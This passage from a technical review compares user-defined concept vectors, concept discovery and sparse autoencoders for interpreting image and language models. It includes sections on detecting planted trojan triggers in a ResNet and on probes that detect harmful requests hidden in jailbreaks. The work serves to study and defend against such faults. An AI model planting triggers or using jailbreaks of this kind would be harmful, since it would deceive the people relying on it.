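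They also tested the procedure on directions from linear probes for labelled facial attributes. The true labels scored 88% and the generated ones 85%, or 87.5% with generated copies. So the language model can name a direction well if the direction corresponds to something with a name, which suggests much of the shortfall for SAE directions comes from the directions themselves. The comparison isn't quite fair to SAEs, though, because any SAE activation above zero counted as the concept being present, while the probes had a threshold chosen to give the best F1 score.

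### Planted signals that users did or did not know about

Good names are useful only if they help someone find a fault. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, again including Been Kim, is the clearest test of whether user-defined concepts do this. The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. To make some of the networks faulty, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

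To confirm the fault, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many the network then assigned to the class with the signal. They considered a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

They then tested saliency maps, TCAV and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. For the bone-age networks, the TCAV concepts were six parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, plus the planted signals.

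When the researchers tested for the planted signal itself, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but detected the blur less reliably. When they tested only the six anatomical concepts, as a user unaware of the signal would, they found no significant difference between faulty and normal networks. This doesn't prove that there is no difference, particularly with so few concepts. Even if there were one, a user with only the faulty network would have nothing to compare its scores with.

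TCAV also gave fewer false alarms than saliency maps, which tended to highlight the signal even in networks that didn't rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues compared faulty networks with normal ones, while Pfau and colleagues, who found a 100% false positive rate, tested whether a score differed from 0.5. A normal network, when available, is a much better baseline than 0.5.

In a second experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them knew about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

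| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Faulty network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were warned in advance and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. Without the warning, explanations lowered its rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, which might lead a cautious user to investigate. But a one-point difference is hard to interpret, because people who were warned and saw only predictions rated the faulty network higher than the normal one.

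Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations can reveal reliance on a visible signal if the user already knows about the signal, and acknowledge that this may seem unsurprising. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods when the signal is unknown, and argues that some methods may be effective.

### Discovery methods on biased data

A discovery method doesn't need the signal specified in advance, but it has to produce a concept that corresponds to it. Adebayo and colleagues tested ACE's first step, which cuts images into segments, on their planted signals. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. They didn't report results for the later steps, clustering and scoring, so the test shows where ACE can fail but not how often the whole method would fail.

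Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested whether people could use discovered concepts to find a classifier's biases. They generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal that differ in leg position, and made the animals' colour and block shape correlate with the class. Participants saw one of three explanations and then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. After exclusions, 192 of the 240 participants remained.

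| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct about colour | Correct about background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images sorted by the classifier's output | 81% | 59% | 96% |
| Images altered to change the output | 85% | 82% | 79% |
| Discovered concepts | 32% | 32% | 19% |

About 81% of the people who saw the discovered concepts thought the background mattered, although the classifier hardly relied on it. Guessing would have given 50%, so the concepts misled people. A grid of images sorted by the classifier's output worked far better, and it requires no access to the network's activations.

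The result gives serious reason to doubt that people can infer a property from highlighted regions. An animal's colour, shape and posture occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the animal can't separate them. Saliency maps have the same problem. However, Sixt and colleagues adapted the method behind ICE to allow negative weights, and in earlier tests concepts of that kind were harder to recognise than NMF's. The five concepts they showed also correlated only weakly with the output. The study doesn't show that NMF or an SAE would do as badly, and it had no group using TCAV.

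#### Auditing the dataset instead

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, use discovered concepts to look for biases in a dataset rather than in a classifier. They train an SAE on CLIP's activations and sort its concepts separately for each class. For sea turtles, "shell" should count as a target concept, which is needed to recognise the class, while "beach" should be a context concept. The method hides the region showing concept $c$, then hides everything else, and measures how well the image still matches the class name:

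$$N = \operatorname{avg}\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x \text{ without } c)}, \qquad S = \operatorname{avg}\frac{P(y \mid \text{only } c)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

Here $P$ is CLIP's similarity between the image and the name of class $y$, averaged over the images of that class. Suppose the similarity is 0.30 for the full picture, 0.20 without the shell and 0.27 with only the shell. Then $N$ is 1.5, $S$ is 0.9 and their average is 1.2. If the similarity is still 0.30 without the beach and 0.15 with only the beach, the average for "beach" is 0.75. Concepts that score well above the class's average become targets, and the rest become context. A context concept counts as a bias if its activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for that class's context concepts.

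GPT-4o names the concepts, but the sorting doesn't use the names, so the method can flag a concept even if its name is bad. A bad name can still prevent a person from understanding the warning.

Choi and Lim tested ConceptScope on datasets with known biases. It retrieved ten test images for each biased attribute, and they counted how many contained the attribute. ConceptScope scored 100% on a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds and on a dataset of faces, but so did two earlier methods. On a harder dataset, it scored 73 to 74%, compared with 60 to 67% for the best competing method. It also found patterns nobody had annotated, such as necklaces on mannequins and ice rinks in New York City.

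These results are good evidence that discovery can find a real bias without labels for it, but they don't measure whether a person would notice the bias among everything else the method flags. Choi and Lim report an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class. At that rate, a dataset with 1,000 classes would have about 2,450 to check, far more than the 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend for an explanation. The threshold also compares concepts only within a class, so something equally common in every class, such as sky, could count as a bias in all of them.

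A classifier trained on a biased dataset may not rely on the bias. To look for such reliance, Choi and Lim grouped ImageNet's test images by how strongly they activated target and bias concepts. Across 34 classifiers, accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong and lower when only the target concept was. This suggests that the biases affect real classifiers, but the two groups of images may differ in other ways.

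### Triggers that the images may not contain

A trojan is a fault that someone deliberately builds into a network, so that a particular trigger in an image produces a chosen wrong answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 for *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. The triggers were small patches, styles applied to the whole picture, or ordinary objects. For example, the network learned to label many pictures containing a fork as a cicada.

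They tested nine methods that generate or assemble images to reveal a trigger. A different group of 100 people used each method and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. No method led to correct answers more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers. They also tested 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a patch, and most did little better than a simple edge detector, if at all. They did not test TCAV or concept discovery.

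Casper and colleagues argue that a method that analyses a dataset can't reveal a trigger that is missing from it, and this applies to concept discovery. If none of the images given to ACE contains a fork, ACE can't return a cluster of forks. TCAV doesn't have this limitation, because a user can supply pictures of forks from anywhere, though the user has to think of forks first.

Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) developed TextCAVs, which makes concept vectors from words, so that users could test ideas as they thought of them, without collecting images. A linear layer translates CLIP's text vectors into the activation space of the network under study, and the rest of the method works like TCAV. They tried it on chest X-rays and ImageNet.

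*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to identify four further, secret trojans. TextCAVs was one of five entries for this task. In its automated version, a language model listed words related to each ImageNet class, and the software ranked the words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to them than a clean one. TextCAVs correctly named all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. An entry that generated images also found all four.

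A user-defined method can find a fault nobody suspected by testing a whole vocabulary. TextCAVs and Discover-then-Name both rely on CLIP and a long list of words, but TextCAVs uses the list to choose which concepts to test, and Discover-then-Name uses it to name the directions its SAE has already found. If "spoon" is missing from the list, TextCAVs never tests it, whereas Discover-then-Name may still find a direction for spoons but give it a poor name. The contest was a favourable case because it had only four secret triggers, all common objects with short names, and the automated search used a clean network for comparison.

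No study appears to have tested user-defined concept vectors and automated concept discovery on the same fault with the same amount of human effort. Adebayo and colleagues come closest, but they tested TCAV fully and only the first step of ACE. A fair comparison would have to count the time spent collecting concept sets for user-defined vectors and the time spent inspecting and naming discovered concepts.

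### A hospital tag in knee X-rays

Adebayo and colleagues introduce their study with an engineer who receives a network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag. This could happen if the tag appeared on every grade 2 X-ray in the training data and on no others.

An engineer using TCAV would probably begin with clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The tag isn't one of these signs, so it would get no score. If the pictures of bone spurs came from the hospital with the tag and the negatives came from elsewhere, the "bone spur" vector would partly represent the tag, and its high score for grade 2 would falsely suggest sound medical reasoning.

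If she does suspect the tag, she can paste it onto half of a set of X-rays and use the other half as negative examples. She then has to test grade 2, since the score for another grade might not rise. She should also include X-rays without the tag in the test, in case the grade 2 score has already levelled off on X-rays that have it.

ACE would begin with 50 grade 2 X-rays, all with the tag. If its segmentation isolated the tag in 25% of them, the tag pieces would come from 12 or 13 images. One piece at each of the three resolutions would give at most 39 pieces. ACE keeps a cluster from so few images only if it has more than 50 pieces, so it would discard this one even though every image had the tag.

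ICE works on whole images, but a tag that covers one cell of a 7 by 7 grid accounts for only about 2% of the activations in the table. A factorisation with ten directions may use all of them for bone and tissue, because that reduces the reconstruction error more than using one for the tag. An SAE with thousands of directions can more easily give the tag its own direction, but someone still has to find that direction and understand its name. CLIP's nearest word might be "text" or "letters", and an engineer who knows that X-rays often have printed markings could easily dismiss it.

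ConceptScope might flag the tag as unusually common in grade 2, though Choi and Lim advise training a new SAE for medical images. The engineer would learn that the dataset has a bias, but not whether her network uses it. If she had only new X-rays from a hospital that doesn't print tags, none of these discovery methods could find the tag.

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes an image-recognition contest in which many horse photographs carried a copyright tag that organisers and participants did not notice for years. The paper argues that explaining a single image can be enough to expose a classifier that relies on such a tag. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports that filters responding to a watermark contributed to the prediction of several classes, including "safe". After the researchers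 switched off the 20 most relevant of these filters one by one, the network could still use other features to recognise safes.

Once the engineer suspects the tag, she can test it without a concept vector by pasting it onto X-rays of other grades and counting how many the network reclassifies as grade 2. Adebayo and colleagues used this method to confirm that their networks were faulty.

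## Labelled directions and sparse autoencoders compared on language-model tasks

Researchers also use both approaches on language models, and since 2025 several teams have compared them on the same models and tasks. When the concept was known in advance, directions fitted to labelled text usually beat directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It remains unclear from this result whether SAEs are useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified.

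### The same two routes in text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes activations for each token at every layer and predicts the next token. To make a concept vector for "baseball", a researcher collects texts about baseball and texts about other things, records their activations at one layer, and either trains a linear probe to separate the two sets or subtracts the second set's average activation from the first's. Either method produces what image-classifier research calls a CAV. To discover concepts automatically, researchers train an SAE on the activations from a large body of text, and another language model describes each direction based on the passages that activate it most.

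Some papers explicitly link concept methods for image models to those for language models. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) groups CAVs with the difference-of-means vectors that language-model researchers use. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image models, treats removing a bias from an image model as equivalent to erasing a concept from a language model. Rao and colleagues chose SAEs for CLIP partly because of results from language models.

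The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes an early use of CAVs on text, to measure how sensitive abusive-language classifiers are to implicit abuse. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) combined CAVs and SAEs by fitting a CAV to an SAE's weights, translating it back into activation space and calculating the usual gradient sensitivity.

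### Adding a direction while the model writes

Language-model researchers often test a direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model generates text:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha v$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation vector for token $i$, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. With SAEs, researchers sometimes fix the direction's weight at a chosen value instead, which they call clamping. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic manipulated a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every response.

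TCAV uses the same kind of vector but calculates the rate at which the output changes for an infinitesimally small step. Suppose a model rarely mentions baseball until its activations reach 5 along the "baseball" direction, and then mentions it often. For a text whose activations are at 1, the derivative is close to zero, so TCAV would find almost no sensitivity. Steering with $\alpha = 6$ moves the activations to 7, and the model starts writing about baseball.

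A large step can push the activations far from any values that ordinary text produces. The model may then produce text that mentions baseball but doesn't answer the user's question or isn't fluent English. A steering test therefore has to measure the quality of the text as well as whether the concept appears.

### Five hundred concepts in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two of Google's open language models. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for these models. The 500 concepts were descriptions of Gemma Scope directions, taken from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE directions.

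For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contained it, and the Gemma model under study supplied 72 ordinary responses as negatives. The test texts also included hard negatives, which used a related word in a different sense, such as a river bank for a concept about finance. Detection scores are AUROC values, the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it.

For steering, the model answered ten instructions per concept at 14 step sizes. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$), and the ratings gave an overall score of

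$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single rating of zero makes the score zero. Wu and colleagues chose the best step size on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (finetuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
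| ReFT-r1 (a labelled direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE direction chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE direction chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

SAEs did worse at detection mostly because the wrong direction was chosen. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to pick the SAE direction that best separated them, the gap to the difference of means shrank from 0.247 to 0.025. They partly blame the automatic descriptions, which tend to focus on single words and miss more abstract ideas. Better descriptions might therefore make SAEs much better detectors, but using labels to choose a direction removes the SAEs' advantage of not needing labels.

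Using labels to choose SAE features didn't improve steering. The linear probe detected concepts nearly perfectly but steered worse than the SAE, so good detection didn't guarantee good steering for labelled vectors either. The earlier example with stripes and brightness suggests why, since adding the best vector for detecting stripes would also change the brightness. The standard CAV comes from a linear classifier, so it is the kind of labelled vector that steered badly here.

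A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the detection test was also fairly easy. One reason may be that GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive training texts and Gemma wrote all the negative ones. A labelled vector could therefore partly represent "written by GPT-4o-mini", much as a "striped" vector can represent "close-up photograph". The hard negatives in the test limit this problem because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too. But Gemma still wrote the ordinary negatives, which may have given the methods trained on labelled texts an advantage over an SAE direction chosen by its description.

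### Few, unbalanced or wrong labels

A probe trained on few labelled texts can easily fit accidental differences. An SAE might help by offering a smaller set of ready-made concepts to choose from. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

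Their SAE probes used labels too:

1. Record the activations at the last token of each text and convert them into SAE weights.
2. Keep the 16 or 128 SAE directions whose average weights differ most between the two labels.
3. Train a logistic regression, a common linear classifier, on those weights alone.

The comparison methods used the activations directly. Kantamneni and colleagues selected the best method for each task on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data, to avoid favouring a method that had done well by luck. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options, which shows how much SAEs add to the methods a researcher already has.

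| Condition | What they varied | Effect of using SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Enough balanced data | – | Slightly worse on average; SAEs selected for 14 of 113 tasks |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training texts | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced labels | 5% to 95% positive | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of them flipped | No average improvement |
| Changed test texts | New languages, names or harder versions of 8 tasks | Often worse |

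For wrong labels and changed texts, the validation data would have been misleading, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression instead.

In one of the eight tasks with changed texts, an SAE direction was accurate but too narrow. The task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single direction did so with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it represented the English phrase and was inactive on the French one.

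The choice of comparison methods considerably affected the results. SAE probes won on 2.2% of the tasks when every method used only the last token. They won on 19.6% when only they could use all tokens, and on 8.7% once the other methods could also combine tokens. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared when the researchers looked for a stronger baseline.

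SAEs were more useful for inspecting the datasets. In a task about distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's, one of the best directions responded mainly to full stops. The researchers then found that the ChatGPT texts ended with a full stop more often than the human texts did. However, they could also find this flaw in the dataset by running the ordinary classifier on other text and looking at the tokens that activated it most.

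In a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, the majority vote of three language models differed from the label for 25% of the sentences. A single SAE direction did considerably better than logistic regression on those sentences. The two were about equally accurate over the whole dataset, so the SAE direction must have done worse on the other sentences.

### Detecting harmful requests

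In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a safety task. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests, even those containing a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to count the words in a dangerous question.

The training set had 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that were not in the training set. The researchers expected a labelled probe to do better on data similar to the training set, but thought a few SAE directions might do better on the new data because they would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

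The linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and over 0.999 on the new data. Single SAE directions couldn't fit even the training examples well. Combining about 20 of them worked on familiar data but was noticeably worse on the new data, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half of the gap for single directions.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs discarded useful information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the new data. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If so, even an SAE that had found every concept the model uses might do badly on this task.

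A reader of their post raised the related objection that the model's version of "harmful" may differ slightly from the one in the labels, so an SAE could represent the model's version correctly but still score worse. Predicting whether the model itself will refuse would be a fairer test. Marks, another interpretability researcher, also argues that experiments with a few SAE directions don't test whether SAEs break activations down completely into clear concepts.

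These objections concern what an SAE reveals about the model, and they don't make SAEs better at detecting harmful requests. Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority but expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring unexplained failures. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga considers the wider turn away from SAEs an overcorrection.

The SAEs did help clean the DeepMind data. An SAE direction that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other differences in format before running the comparison. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on those differences.

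### Replies and re-runs in 2026

The strongest reply to AxBench concerns the descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with topic tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They matched SAE directions to tags as follows:

1. For each direction and post, calculate the share of tokens on which the direction is active.
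2. Predict that the post has the tag if this share exceeds a threshold.
3. Score the match with a version of the F1 score that heavily penalises activity on posts without the tag.
4. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and directions with little estimated influence on the output, then keep the 50 best matches.

This resembles the way Network Dissection labels neurons.

They then steered Gemma-2-9B by clamping each direction at a strength chosen for it. On several forums, the SAE directions scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. Directions chosen without the estimate of influence did nearly as well, so matching a direction to a tag was often enough to find one that changed the output.

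The result is good evidence that AxBench underestimated some SAE directions, but the two tests chose their concepts differently. Wu and colleagues fixed 500 concepts and tested the SAE on all of them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the pairs that matched best, so a user with a particular concept in mind may find no suitable direction. Their LoRA figure also came from tests on AxBench's concepts. Prompting improved with the new tags too, which suggests that some of the tags were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that SAE steering also came much closer to prompting on the concept rating alone, which better labels would explain. A comparison with difference-of-means vectors fitted to the same tags would show more clearly whether labelled vectors still have an advantage.

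*Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a newer type of SAE that beats earlier ones on SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE tests, but improves probing results only marginally on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) argues that the standard measures may overstate how useful SAEs are in practice. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examines the separate question of whether SAEs beat random baselines.

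The true concepts in a real language model are unknown, so a poor SAE score could reflect bad labels. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from known directions. The best SAE detected the known concepts with an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained on the true labels. SAEs can therefore do worse than probes even when the labels are perfect, at least on artificial data.

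Linear probes can fail on new combinations of concepts, according to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026). In one of its tests, the training data combine concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. A probe for concept 1 can then learn to give a lower score when concept 3 is present, and miss concept 1 when both appear together. This can happen when a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. SAEs also failed on new combinations, but sparse coding, which searches for the best weights for each input instead of computing them in one pass, recovered the concepts. The main problem appears to be the SAE's learned dictionary, not its encoder, because searching for the best weights with the same dictionary didn't close the gap.

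### An argument for using SAEs on unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results and the successes of SAEs concern different tasks. By an "unknown" concept they mean one that the researcher can't name as the answer in advance, even if it is perfectly familiar. A researcher knows what surprise is, for example, but may not know that it makes people click on headlines. Their argument has five steps:

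1. In the studies where SAEs did badly, the researcher specified the concept first, whether to detect it, steer towards it or remove it.
2. Other methods have natural advantages at such tasks. An SAE's reconstruction contains no information that the original activations lack, and developers train language models to follow prompts.
3. Those methods are less suited to listing concepts that nobody has specified.
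4. SAEs have done well at tasks where the concept is the result, such as finding what makes headlines popular.
5. Researchers can check a discovered concept afterwards without the SAE, so an unreliable direction does less harm than it would in a detector.

They conclude that SAEs are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts even if they are worse at acting on known ones.

The point about information is true, but a representation with less information can still be easier to learn from. This is why Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help when examples were scarce. Their experiments, and DeepMind's measurement of what the reconstruction lost, are better evidence than the general argument.

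The evidence that SAEs are good at discovery comes from a few cases. In the headline study, researchers trained an SAE on vectors that represent texts, selected the directions that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or direct prompting did, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. The study's first author is also one of the Peng paper's two lead authors.

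In another study, a language model wrote a couplet that rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". A direction for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggests it had planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model. Few people would have thought to test for "rabbit" at that point in the text.

However, methods other than SAEs can also discover concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues found the full-stop problem with an ordinary classifier trained on labels for ChatGPT's writing, with none for punctuation. Checking an SAE's concepts afterwards cannot recover one that is missing from its dictionary. Because an SAE offers thousands of candidates, some will predict headline clicks by chance, so researchers need to check the selected ones on new data.

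The division into known and unknown concepts also leaves out the case in which a researcher knows the concept but has no data that isolate it. A commenter on the DeepMind post argues that interpretability could help most here, and cites a test on biographies in which gender was a misleading clue. Researchers could remove the model's reliance on gender by picking out the relevant SAE directions, without labelled examples that separated gender from the other clues. The commenter admits that deleting gendered words also worked well, which makes the result less impressive. Another reader doubts that this case would arise often, because people could usually collect the missing data.

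This is the same difficulty as in the dataset where red and triangles always appeared together. An SAE trained on more varied data might have a separate direction for each property, if the model itself represents them separately.

### How much the vision work already implied

When someone supplies a labelled concept, a probe chooses the direction that best fits those labels, while an SAE chooses directions that reconstruct activations. Any SAE direction $d_i$ is also available to the probe. If $L(w)$ is the error of direction $w$ on the labelled training examples, then

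$$\min_w L(w) \leq \min_i L(d_i)$$

The best possible probe therefore can't do worse than the best SAE direction on those examples. The same reasoning applies when comparing a CAV with the directions that ICE or CRAFT finds in an image classifier. Smith and colleagues expected labelled directions to do better when clean labels are plentiful, which could be predicted without experiments on language models.

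But the inequality applies only to the training examples. It doesn't establish what happens with few labels, wrong labels or new kinds of text, and the 2025 experiments provided evidence on all three. It also doesn't apply to steering, where the goal isn't to fit the labels well. In AxBench, for example, linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs.

The vision studies had also shown the other half of the distinction. TCAV could detect a hospital tag when researchers tested for it, but not when they tested only anatomical concepts. Peng and colleagues come close to connecting their distinction to these results when they contrast SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which require someone to choose the concepts before training. The connection itself is an inference from the two sets of experiments.

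*EIS XIII* (2024) criticises an Anthropic paper on SAEs for omitting earlier research on interpretability illusions, though the example it gives of that research is a study of a language model, not an image classifier.

### What is different about language models

Labelled examples are much cheaper for text than for images. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each generated example, so the 144 examples for one concept cost less than one cent, and examples for 16,000 concepts would cost under $140. They generated data for about that many concepts and used it to train labelled dictionaries as large as an SAE's. They took their list of concepts from SAE descriptions and learned the directions from the labelled examples. This resembles TextCAVs, except that the vocabulary came from an SAE.

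The dictionaries are also far larger. ACE starts with 25 clusters per class, while Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million directions. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain an unexpected concept, but no one can read a million descriptions, and the descriptions are sometimes wrong. One direction identified Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors, so someone searching the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it.

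Finally, researchers can see what a direction does in a language model by moving the activations along it and reading the text the model writes. If the text keeps mentioning baseball, that is direct evidence for the label "baseball", and it doesn't depend on which texts the researchers used to name the direction. In an image classifier, moving the activations changes only the scores for a fixed list of classes, so researchers still have to guess which property the direction represents.

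Successful steering shows only that the direction can make the concept appear in the model's output. To learn whether the model used that direction for a particular answer, a researcher would have to remove it while the model generates that answer and see whether the answer changes.

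## Random controls and data dependence for features found in language models

A user-defined concept vector can look important because its random baseline is weak, and it can change when the example images come from another dataset. Experiments on language models suggest that SAEs have both problems too, even though they need neither a concept set nor a negative set. However, the random controls for SAEs test something different from those for concept vectors.

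### SAEs with frozen parts

Each direction in an SAE's dictionary (its decoder vector) has a matching encoder vector, which determines when the direction is active. Language-model researchers call the pair a feature. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE scores when training can't freely change one of the two vectors. They compared ordinary SAEs with three controls:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder vectors are random and never change, but the encoder trains normally.
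- With a soft-frozen decoder, the decoder vectors start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder vectors are random and never change. Training adjusts only the decoder and the level at which each feature switches on.

Most of the experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE had 73,728 features and trained on 500 million tokens of web text. Korznikov and colleagues scored the SAEs on four measures:

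- Reconstruction is the share of the variance in the activations that the SAE reproduces.
- For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini describes a feature from up to 15 passages that activate it. It then uses the description to judge which of 100 new passages activate the feature. Half of them do, so guessing gives 0.5.
- For sparse probing, a linear classifier predicts a label, such as a person's profession, from the one feature that best separates the labelled texts. Guessing gives 0.5 here too.
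- For causal editing, the researchers replace some of the feature weights for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages the success at changing the target fact and at leaving the others alone.

The table shows results for one type of SAE, with about 160 features active per token. The number in the paper's summary comes from the control in bold.

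| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | **0.79** | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | **0.87** | – | – |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | **0.69** | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | **0.73** | 0.55 | 0.64 |

(The main text gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE's interpretability, so the 0.87 in the summary presumably also refers to it.)

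No single control matches the trained SAE on every measure. The summary takes the best control for each measure, which makes the controls look stronger as a group than any one of them is. In reconstruction, the soft-frozen SAE explains 0.79 of the variance against 0.85 for the trained SAE, so it leaves about 45% more unexplained.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't be used to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

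### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

Three of the four headline figures come from the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions are not purely random. If $r$ is a direction's random starting point, training can move it as far as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$ and all three vectors have length 1. The training data determine $u$, so the learned component can be as large as 0.6.

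That leaves a lot of room for learning. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with a given concept's direction. Training can raise a soft-frozen direction's similarity to about 0.6 by setting its $u$ to the concept's direction. With 73,728 random starting points, the one closest to the concept's direction would start at about 0.09 and could reach 0.67.

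Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that a soft-frozen dictionary can align with an arbitrary feature is below $10^{-315}$. Their calculation is for an exact match between a direction and the feature. It doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6, which could be enough to make the direction useful for reconstruction or editing.

Their own results for tighter limits show that the learned component matters. All of these SAEs started from uniformly random directions, while the frozen decoder in the previous table used random directions that followed the spread of real activations, so the last row differs a little from that decoder.

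| Minimum similarity to the start | Largest learned component | Reconstruction | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Tightening the limit from 0.80 to 0.95 lowers reconstruction by only 0.09, but removing the remaining learned component of 0.31 lowers it by 0.26. Causal editing follows the same pattern. Small learned adjustments to random directions therefore account for much of the performance on both measures. This fits the researchers' suggestion that ordinary SAEs also get most of their reconstruction from small adjustments, but it isn't evidence that random directions do as well as learned ones.

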